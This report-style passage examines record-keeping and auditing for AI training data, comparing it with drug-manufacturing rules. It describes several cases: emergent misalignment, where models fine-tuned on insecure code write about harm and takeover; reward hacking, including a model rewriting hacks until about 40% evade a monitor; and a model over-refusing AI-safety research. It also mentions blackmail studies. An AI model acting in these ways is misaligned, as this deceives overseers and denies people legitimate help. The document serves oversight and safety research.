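Mixing in human data is a common remedy for model collapse, but it works only if the developer knows which data is human. Each example should therefore be labeled as written by a person or by a model. These labels are less reliable when raters secretly use chatbots.

### Insecure code and wider misconduct

Unlike subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that looks irrelevant, emergent misalignment starts with data that is visibly bad in one narrow way and makes the model behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on answers that contained insecure code. Some of the models then wrote about harming people and taking over the world in reply to unrelated questions.

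*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code framed as educational had this effect. A useful record would therefore include the request as well as the code.

The usual figure of about 20% misaligned answers for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The better estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

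Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training one version of each on secure code and another on insecure code. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, and about a confrontation with a gun when trained on insecure code.

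GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one of the two. The two consistent cases each had more than 200 billion parameters. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, and significant misalignment appeared only later. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. That is useful advice, but developers would already have to be testing for misalignment to know when to stop.

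Bad data on other subjects can also cause emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in several domains and in reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning. Training on a small amount of harmless data reversed it, and a pattern in the model's internal activity sometimes revealed it before ordinary tests did.

The form of the data seems to matter too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which test questions would get misaligned answers. A review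 of the data alone therefore could not settle whether it is safe.

### Whether testing or lineage would catch these faults

The argument for drug-style rules assumes that tests of the finished model can miss corrupt data. These experiments support that premise less directly than they seem to, because they mostly show that people cannot find the fault by reading the data. The researchers found the effects by testing the trained models. If every answer had a 6% chance of being misaligned, a sample of 50 would include at least one misaligned answer about 95% of the time (1 − 0.94^50).

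But the researchers knew what to test for, whereas a company that fine-tuned a model on code would naturally test its coding. Anyone who tested Vo and colleagues' tenth generation without the system prompt would have found nothing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so even a test for the teacher's known trait can miss the effect. The premise therefore holds for faults that people don't think to test for, or that they test for under the wrong conditions.

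Lineage records, which link a model to the data and models behind it, would have helped most with subliminal learning. The number lists showed no sign of the teacher's preference for owls, but a record of its prompt would have included the instruction to love them. If the preference had come from the teacher's training instead, the record would still have identified which model to test. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking the source of data and testing the model that wrote it may work where filtering fails. The teacher can also be much easier to test than its descendants. Vo and colleagues' first model mentioned owls in every answer, while the tenth generation did so in about one in five.

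The record has to go back more than one step. The model that wrote the tenth generation's data had trained only on numbers, so a list of immediate sources would have looked harmless. The record should also name each model's base model, because a teacher and student that share one carry more risk. If a developer later found that a teacher was misaligned, the developer could use the record to find every model that had learned from that teacher.

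Lineage records would have done less to prevent emergent misalignment. A competent programmer could see that the code was insecure without knowing where it came from, and knowing the source would not have shown anyone that training on the code would change a model's answer about a friend's betrayal. Records would still help repair the model. A developer that had saved the model at intervals could return to the last version that passed a broader test and compare the training data used before and after that point.

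### AI-written records at Purolea

The FDA has dealt with a drug firm that let AI write documents and did not check them properly. Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic products and sold some of them for shingles and genital herpes. It told inspectors in October 2025 that it had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product.

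FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (April 2, 2026) says that a firm may use AI to help write documents such as specifications and procedures but must check that they are accurate and comply with the rules. It treats failure to do so as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting these documents. Purolea had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors raised this, the firm replied that it did not know validation was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

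Besides the problems with AI, inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), the letter was the fourth from the agency to mention AI. An attorney interviewed by Eglovitch (2026) for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* said the letter did not mean the agency was against AI.

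Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorized member of its quality unit must review and clear any AI agent's output or recommendation. A small drug firm can do that because it has few specifications and procedures. For an AI developer, the closest equivalents are the principles, prompts and filtering rules, which a person can also read in full. Reviewing every synthetic example this way would be much harder.

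### Europe's draft Annex 22

Europe may soon have more detailed rules on AI in drug manufacturing. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* between July and October 2025. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA (2026) expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026. It was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

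Because generative AI and large language models can give different outputs for the same input, the draft says firms should not use them in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow firms to use them for less critical work if qualified staff were responsible for checking that the outputs were suitable.

That position may soften. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the notice for a workshop held in June and July 2026, says the consultation suggested support for allowing generative models. The agency asked experts how far guardrails can prevent fabricated data, and whether some decisions are too critical for these models under any combination of guardrails and human oversight.

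The draft's detailed data rules cover data used to test a model, not to train it. Firms would have to justify excluding any test data and record how many times they had used the test data. The draft advises against using generative AI to create test data or labels, and asks any firm that does so for a full justification. AI developers could sensibly take a similar approach, training on synthetic examples but keeping some tests that people wrote and judged. Otherwise they could miss a mistake shared by the model that wrote the examples and the model that judged the results.

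### Whether reviewers can keep up

Synthetic data is easier to document than human labels in several ways. Developers don't have to check whether a worker has rented out an account, and they can log everything the model writes without invading a worker's privacy. They can also change one principle, regenerate the whole dataset and compare the results, which would be slow and expensive with thousands of raters. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues argued that people can learn little about a model's goals from tens of thousands of published human labels because nobody can take in their combined effect, whereas anyone can read a short list of principles.

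This is a good argument about where the data came from, but it does not show that the model followed the principles. Checking the 731,000 revisions from Anthropic's 2022 research project at one minute each would take about 12,200 hours, or six years for one person working full time. Reviewers would also tire and start approving revisions out of habit.

Reading a random sample is usually enough to find common, visible faults. In the puzzle dataset that Khalifa and colleagues built, about 1.2% of the solutions were cheats. A random sample of 250 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.988^250), almost regardless of the full dataset's size. The same sample would have only a 2.5% chance of including a fault that affected one example in 10,000.

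Some faults become visible only when a reviewer looks at many outputs together. Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A comparison of several months of ratings then showed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and its reports lacked the words the tool relied on. A developer that records the prompt, principle and model version for each synthetic example could sort the examples by these fields to look for similar patterns.

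Using more models as reviewers would allow more examples to be checked but would not catch every kind of fault. Gisler and colleagues had a second model recheck the paraphrases of unrelated sentences that the first had accepted, and it agreed on about 98% of them. Both models checked whether the meaning had changed, and it mostly had not, but the paraphrases still passed on the preference for dolphins.

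The person who approves a pipeline therefore cannot honestly vouch for every example in it, but they can confirm that they read the prompts and principles, checked a random sample, compared outputs across sources and tested the model that wrote the data. The approval should list those checks and their results, since a signature alone could hide the same reliance on AI that the FDA found at Purolea.

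## Audit trails: linking the records to the trained model

Lineage records help an investigator only if nobody has altered them and they describe the data the model was trained on. A drug laboratory protects its audit trail, the time-stamped log of every change, partly by denying administrator rights to the people who run the tests. AI developers can add a mathematical check that exposes even an administrator's changes, as long as someone the administrator doesn't control holds a copy of one short number.

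### How one altered label comes to light

The check uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10^77 possible outputs, so finding a second file with the same hash is impractical by any published method.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each new hash from the latest record and the previous hash together. Suppose four preference labels arrive, each coded as the rater's number followed by 1 for the left response or 2 for the right. A toy version that a reader can check by hand is

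new hash = last three digits of (31 × previous hash + record)

starting from a previous hash of 0. Someone later changes the second label from right to left.

| Label | Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20871 | 871 | 871 |
| 2 | 31402, changed to 31401 | 403 | 402 |
| 3 | 20872 | 365 | 334 |
| 4 | 55121 | 436 | 475 |

An auditor who noted the final hash of 436 can repeat the calculation, get 475 and know that something has changed. If the original hashes are still on file, the first mismatch points to label 2. A chain built with SHA-256 works the same way, but the toy function would be easy to defeat because it has only 1,000 outputs.

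Checking one label in a hash chain requires recomputing the hashes of the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. A million records take 20 rounds, because 2^20 is just over a million. To prove that a label belongs to the dataset, the developer gives the auditor the label and 20 hashes (640 bytes), and the auditor uses them to recalculate the root. The auditor never sees the other 999,999 records, which may contain private conversations.

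Hashes can also make deletion requests easier to handle. If the log holds only the hash of a user's prompt, the developer can erase the prompt without breaking the chain. The developer should add a random number to each prompt before hashing it, and erase that number along with the prompt. Otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and test the guess against the hash.

### From the dataset to the model

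The person who approves a dataset signs its root with a private digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who approved that exact version. The training software recalculates the root from the files it opens and does not start training if the result differs from the signed root. It records the root in the run's log and, when training ends, adds a hash of the model's weights, the numbers set by training. An auditor can then trace a released model back to its training run, the dataset version and a single label.

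*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of this kind with three layers. The first captures events. Training software automatically reports the start of each run, the model's scores and each saved copy of the model, while people enter approvals, exceptions to the usual rules and formal statements about matters such as data licences. The second layer stores these events in a hash chain. The third lets an auditor check the chain and retrieve every record about one model or dataset.

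These audit trails log decisions as well as technical events because existing tools often record a run's settings but not who approved it or why. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could use the trail to look up which version was live, what data it had trained on and who had approved it, but they would still have to study other logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got that advice.

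Ojewale and colleagues discuss human feedback only briefly. They want the log to cover where the feedback came from, the preference datasets and reward models it produced, and the training runs that used them, but they do not list what to keep about each label. Their prototype records a dataset's version, source and number of rows, but a hash of its contents is optional. The hash should be compulsory for preference data, because without it a developer could not use the log to detect a flipped label, which leaves the number of rows unchanged.

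They also suggest a way for organisations to cooperate without sharing raw logs, which would suit data vendors. A vendor could give the developer signed hashes and a few harmless details, and keep the raters' full records itself. If an inspector later asked for the originals, the hashes would show whether the vendor had changed them since the sale.

Keeping an audit trail takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports that a similar tool took 22 to 39 microseconds to record an event and 1.21 seconds to check 100,000 events. At those speeds, a developer could log a million labels in under a minute and check them in about 12 seconds.

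### What the log cannot prove

Nakrani made 2,000 test changes to finished logs by editing, deleting, inserting or reordering events, and the tool detected all of them. But none of the tests included rebuilding the chain after the change. An administrator who controls the storage could change label 2 in the example and save 402, 334 and 475 as the new hashes, and the chain would then pass every check. To prevent this, Nakrani proposes regularly publishing the latest hash through an independent service, which the tool does not yet do. If a developer did this every night, an administrator would have at most a day to make undetectable changes.

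Publication also protects the end of the log. Deleting the fourth label leaves a valid chain that ends in 365, and only someone who knew it had ended in 436 would notice. Ojewale and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the check when they write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has cut it short.

An unaltered entry can still be false. If a worker lets a chatbot choose between two responses, the log will show the worker's name beside the chatbot's choice. At Ranbaxy, a chain with published hashes would have exposed the overwriting of failed results. It would also have made backdating difficult, since nobody can insert a new test into a month whose final hash is already public. But it would not have exposed results for nonexistent samples if an analyst had typed them in on the claimed day. Developers can reduce the risk of false entries by logging each click directly from the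 rating screen, because entries are much easier to make up in a spreadsheet that a vendor sends once a week.

### Finding 250 bad labels in a million

A preference record with its prompt, two responses and metadata might take up 10 kilobytes. A million of them fill 10 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so review time is a much tighter limit than storage.

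Suppose a vendor invented 250 of the million labels. The chance that a random check of 1,000 finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1,000 = 0.22

and a 95% chance requires about 12,000 labels, or 200 hours of reading. This assumes that reviewers recognise every invented label they see. If they miss half, they need to read about 24,000. Finding one also leaves 249 in the data, although the developer can then pull out everything with the same rater code or from the same delivery.

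Reviewers can find invented labels far more easily if they know which accounts to check. Suppose 20,000 of the labels came from accounts that share IP addresses, and all 250 invented labels are among them. One in 80 labels in that group would then be invented.

| Where reviewers look | Labels read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset, at random | 1,000 | 22% |
| Whole dataset, at random | 12,000 | 95% |
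| Suspicious group with all 250 | 240 | 95% |
| Suspicious group with none | 20,000 | 0% |

The last row is the reason to keep some random checks, particularly since a vendor who learns the rules behind risk-based review can avoid triggering them. A random sample also gives an estimate for the whole dataset. If reviewers read 3,000 random labels and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 labels in the dataset has a fault they would recognise.

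Software can read everything, but it also misses some problems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of one key part of the system that monitors reinforcement learning. Researchers gave this part examples of reward hacks, tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and it reliably caught about 90% of them. It missed one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it, and another that the prompt had described as permissible.

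The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught. The model could see the monitor's reasoning and had up to 50 attempts. After rewriting, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. Even so, people should read a random sample of what an automated reviewer approves.

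### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include them when they looked into the complaints. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after the problem had worsened with GPT-5.4.

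The first clue was a setting that let users choose a "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions on average as other responses. Researchers then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

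Training had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet goblins became more common without it at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks that reusing outputs helped to spread the habit, because developers fine-tune models on text that earlier training produced. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins, and further digging turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

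OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. A lineage record that marked which fine-tuning examples came from Nerdy training could have shortened the search, though someone would still have had to suspect the personality first.

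Detailed records made this investigation possible, since it relied on matching outputs with their tasks and scores. Its explanation is incomplete, though. OpenAI does not say why the reward favoured creatures, and its evidence for the spread is that two rates rose together, with no comparison to a model trained without the reward. Goblins are also unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for the word. A change such as slightly too much deference would be harder to trace because no single word marks it.

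### Reward code that saw the model's reasoning

Anthropic's recent fault was harder to see in the model's output. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Developers try not to reward or punish this reasoning because the model could learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error occurred only in operating a computer through its screen, office tasks and a small set of science and maths problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

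A hash chain would not have flagged the faulty code if it was the version Anthropic had approved. Somebody had to look at what the code received. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes would probably have been enough. A fault in 8% of episodes has a 99.98% chance of appearing in such a sample (1 − 0.92^100), but the reviewer would also have needed to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be in the input.

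An earlier error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, so a random check of 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including one of them. The exposed samples came near the end of training, when they could still have affected the model's behaviour. Redwood Research suggests aiming some audits at the most influential parts of training, which is a form of risk-based review.

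It also proposes a test in which software changes only the reasoning in a random set of episodes and checks whether the reward changes. This seems the best of the suggestions, because it tests the rule directly and nobody has to read thousands of transcripts. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, but admits it is guessing about how Anthropic works internally.

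### Testing a model without its records

An outsider who cannot see a developer's log can still query the model. Two 2026 studies report high success rates in using queries to determine whether a developer fine-tuned a model on a particular collection of text, which is a fairly narrow question.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for hiding invisible characters in documents before their owner releases them. The characters form a cue and a reply, and a model trained on enough marked documents tends to produce the reply when it receives the cue. The auditor also tries 99 similar marks that nobody has used. If the model never saw the documents, the real mark would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

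The method succeeded in 29 of 30 combinations of mark, dataset and model, with no false alarms. It usually needed dozens of marked documents, and a developer who knows about the marks can strip out the invisible characters. Li and colleagues do not claim that it works for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A vendor could mark the written demonstrations it sells, but not raters' clicks, which contain no text.

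*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require marking the data. It compares the meaning and vocabulary of many model outputs with those of a sample of the owner's data. For example, a model trained on an online clinic's conversations still favoured words such as "query" and "consult" when the conversations had been paraphrased before training. The method correctly identified the owner's data 95.62% of the time and wrongly flagged a model 4.38% of the time. These figures are averages over the range of settings in which the method worked well, so it may do worse on a new case.

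An older approach, membership inference, looks for text that a model predicts unusually well. When Huang and colleagues tried it on the clinic's data, it identified the wrong source in all four versions of the test. They attribute this to the simple language of the rival dataset, which a chatbot had written and which is easier to predict than real patients' conversations.

A 4.38% error rate also matters more when an inspector checks a model against many collections. Suppose an inspector tests a model against 100 vendors' collections and the developer used two of them. On average, the test would produce 1.9 correct matches and 4.3 false ones, so only about three in ten matches would be correct. That is accurate enough to help an inspector decide whose records to request, but not to justify a penalty.

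Both methods work only if the auditor already has the suspected data, and neither can reveal who made a label, what instructions the rater had or whether someone changed the label later. They cannot replace a developer's records, but they could help catch a developer whose log leaves out a whole dataset.

### How far a record explains a value

Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that a trained model's weights do not identify the examples it was trained on. A log can establish that a label was in the training data, but Ojewale and colleagues accept that the order of events in a log does not prove that one caused another.

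The direct way to find out what an example did is to retrain the model without it, but testing a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model:

change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) × g(q) · H⁻¹g(z)

Here q is the behaviour to explain, such as a particular refusal, z is the training example to remove, and n is the number of training examples. The function g gives the gradient of the training loss, and H measures how that loss curves around the model's current parameters. A positive result means removing the example would make the behaviour less likely. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

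It is unclear how well the approximations work on real training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on pretraining data did not verify that the high-scoring examples had the property in question. If a model politely refuses a question about ibuprofen, the top examples might share the refusal, the politeness or just the word "ibuprofen". *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) creates a known answer by planting a small set of bad examples in clean data and checking whether the method ranks them highest. This is a fair test for sabotage, but it doesn't cover values that a model picked up from ordinary data, where there are no planted examples to check against.

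Newer methods may do better. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports strong agreement between its estimates and the results of retraining from scratch. However, different methods can give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer could guard against this by naming its method in the log before running the analysis, just as drug firms must set the number of retests before they see the results.

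Even a perfect ranking might not explain a value, because the cause may lie in the mix of examples. Anthropic lists this as a possible source of misalignment and describes a model that refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced the refusals to an imbalance between its safety datasets, which had made the model more likely to refuse prompts written in a certain style. It then confirmed that the style itself affected how often the model refused. An auditor could have read the most influential refusals one at a time without finding anything wrong.

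The most convincing evidence still comes from training a model with and without part of the data, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they studied blackmail. An audit trail makes that experiment much easier, because the developer can rebuild the exact dataset and leave out one part. Repeating the full training of a frontier model would be very expensive, so developers would probably use smaller models or shorter runs and accept some doubt about whether the result holds for the full model.

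## Law, inspection and penalties for AI training data

Drug firms must by law keep certain records and let inspectors read them, whereas an AI developer can keep even a perfect audit trail private. Governments have begun to write rules on AI training data, but most of these rules only call for descriptions of whole datasets. Of the main rules and standards, a voluntary Chinese standard comes closest to specifying what to record when one person judges one pair of responses.

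### Europe and California

Article 10 is one of two places where the EU's AI Act deals with training data. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must have suitable practices for tracking where data came from and for annotating, labelling and cleaning it. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which anyone buying preference labels could usefully ask about too. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose.

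The duties in Article 10 have not started yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because many people use it, so most preference data would fall outside Article 10 anyway.

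Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market, including those behind chatbots, and requires developers to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that this includes data for alignment and fine-tuning. But a developer that hired raters only has to tick "yes" under "other sources of data" and describe the data in a few words. The template does not specifically require developers to disclose the number of labels, the vendor or the raters' instructions.

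Developers report the total amount of text in one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. A million preference comparisons of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, or 0.01% of 10 trillion. A developer well above 10 trillion tokens could discard all its preference data and still report the same range.

Developers must also maintain confidential technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, covering where their data came from and how they curated it. An official could learn much more from it than from the public summary, but it is still a description of the data, not the original record of each label.

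The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets online. The law counts fine-tuning as training. The summary must give the types of labels, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates, whether the developer cleaned the data and why, and whether it used synthetic data. Conventus Law, a legal news site, notes that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. A developer could probably meet the requirement on labels with a line such as "human preference comparisons, 1–10 million, collected 2024–2026".

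### China's standards

Two Chinese national standards on training data took effect on 1 November 2025. One of them, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674), from the market regulator SAMR (2025), covers organisations that run labelling work. It explicitly includes preference labels, which it defines as scores or rankings of different responses to the same prompt.

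Many of the requirements for labelling resemble those that drug inspectors check. The labelling platform must log who did what and when. Labellers must pass an exam before they start, and nobody may review their own work. When someone corrects a label, the organisation must keep both the old and new versions and record who made each one and when. An assessor can test the log by carrying out a typical action on the platform and checking that the log recorded it correctly.

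The test for accepting a batch is weaker. If more than 5% of the safety labels in a batch fail review, the organisation must discard the batch. So if reviewers rejected 400 of 10,000 labels because a vendor had invented them, the organisation would have to correct those 400 but could keep the other 9,600. In a comparable situation, EMA stopped trusting any of GVK's studies. The 5% limit is also ten times the share of malicious labels (0.5%) that badly damaged a reward model in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. Because reviewers mainly check the content of a label, an invented label with an acceptable answer could also pass.

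SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. They must give each batch of training data an identifier so it can be traced later. If they train on another AI service's output, they must record the provider, the version and the date. They must also promptly delete the intermediate data that filtering produces. This probably reduces the risk of leaks, but it could destroy the rejected examples an inspector would need to judge the filter, so it is close to the opposite of the drug rule on complete data.

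Neither standard is binding by itself. *GB/T 45674-2025* (2025), a catalogue entry for the labelling standard, lists it as "recommended". But China's binding *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies to write clear labelling rules, assess the quality of labels and spot-check them. Officials can also make a company explain the source, scale and labelling rules of its training data.

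A third standard helps officials register public AI services. According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies and assessors may use it with the other two. A company that needs to register therefore has a practical reason to follow a recommended standard. But CSET wrote in a December 2025 summary that it was unclear how far Chinese companies would follow these standards in their rush to develop new models.

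### How the rules compare with ALCOA

Other guidance is voluntary and more general. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026), from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, tells organisations to weigh quality against cost and to accept that errors will occur. It recommends particular care over provenance and auditability in high-risk uses. ISO/IEC 5259, an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning, is also voluntary.

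| Rule | Binding? | Who it covers | Does it reach individual preference labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Only as part of a dataset for such a system |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 summary | Yes | Providers of general-purpose models | No |
| California AB 2013 | Yes | Developers of generative AI for public use in California | No, only the types of label |
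| China, GB/T 45674 | No | Organisations that run labelling work | Yes |
| China, GB/T 45652 | No | Companies offering generative AI to the public | No, it identifies training batches |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | No | Organisations that adopt it | Depends on how they apply it |
| Japan AISI guidebook | No | Organisations that choose to use it | No specific duty |

The rules in the first four rows impose duties specific enough to compare with each of the drug regulators' terms. The comparison below adds "complete" to the original five terms and includes GB/T 45652 with the other Chinese standard.

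| Term | EU, Article 10 | EU, public summary | California | China's two standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Origin of the data | Models that produced synthetic data | Sources or owners of datasets | Person behind each logged action |
| Legible | Assumptions about what the data measure | Description in ordinary language | Types of label | Written labelling rules |
| Contemporaneous | No specific duty | Latest month of collection | Collection period and date of first use | Time of each action and correction |
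| Original | No specific duty | No specific duty | Whether the developer modified the data | Original label kept after a correction |
| Accurate | Free of errors as far as possible | Summary itself must be accurate | No specific duty | Review against the labelling rules |
| Complete | Complete as far as possible for the purpose | All training stages, in outline | All datasets, in outline | Review records kept, but filtering leftovers deleted |

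Of these, only Article 10 sets a broad legal standard for the data themselves, and it does not apply to most chatbots. The two disclosure laws mainly require developers to describe their data. Even GB/T 45674 does not mention the order in which a rater saw the responses or how strongly the rater preferred one, so a developer could follow it closely and still be unable to tell whether raters preferred the responses they chose or habitually clicked the one on the left.

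### Who would inspect

The AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can check whether a developer correctly filled in the public summary of its training content and ask for changes, but the European Commission says it will not check the content work by work. Orrick reports that the Omnibus clarified the office's powers to inspect remotely and on site. These powers cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include most leading chatbots. An inspector could visit a developer, but no EU rule specifically requires developers to keep the original of each preference label.

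Outsiders in the United States have so far inspected AI companies mainly by invitation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

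Neither arrangement appears to include a regular audit of preference or fine-tuning data, although someone with an employee's access might be able to see the data. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined a different question, whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might be misaligned. For that report, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

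METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its evidence included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is far more than most outsiders get, but Anthropic wrote much of it. A drug inspector can ask for the laboratory's own data instead of relying on the firm's account of them. METR (2026) did keep the kind of record of changes that a drug inspector would want, publishing both the original and the updated review with an appendix on the differences.

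Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 as part of a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work before anyone has settled whether those controls cover training data.

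Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York focus on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. If the Illinois audits do too, an auditor would probably look at preference records only when the developer's framework had promised to keep them.

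A basic inspection of preference data would not take long. An inspector could pick 100 labels at random from those used to train a released model and ask for the original record of each. If 5% of the labels had no original record, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^100). The inspector could then trace a few raters through payment records and watch a new label enter the log, as the Chinese standard suggests. The inspector has to choose the sample, because a company that chose it could prepare those 100 records in advance.

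### Retraining, withdrawal and deletion

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if its public summary breaks the rules. The fine covers only the summary, so a developer that honestly disclosed its use of hired raters would not owe it just because a vendor had made up half the labels. California's act contains no penalty.

When the data supporting a medicine prove false, regulators can suspend it until its maker supplies a new study. If the medicine passes, it can return to sale unchanged, because the false data didn't affect its composition. False preference labels, however, have already influenced the model trained on them. If new labels from another vendor showed that most of the old ones were right, that would be a reason to leave the model alone. Otherwise the developer has to repair, retrain or withdraw it.

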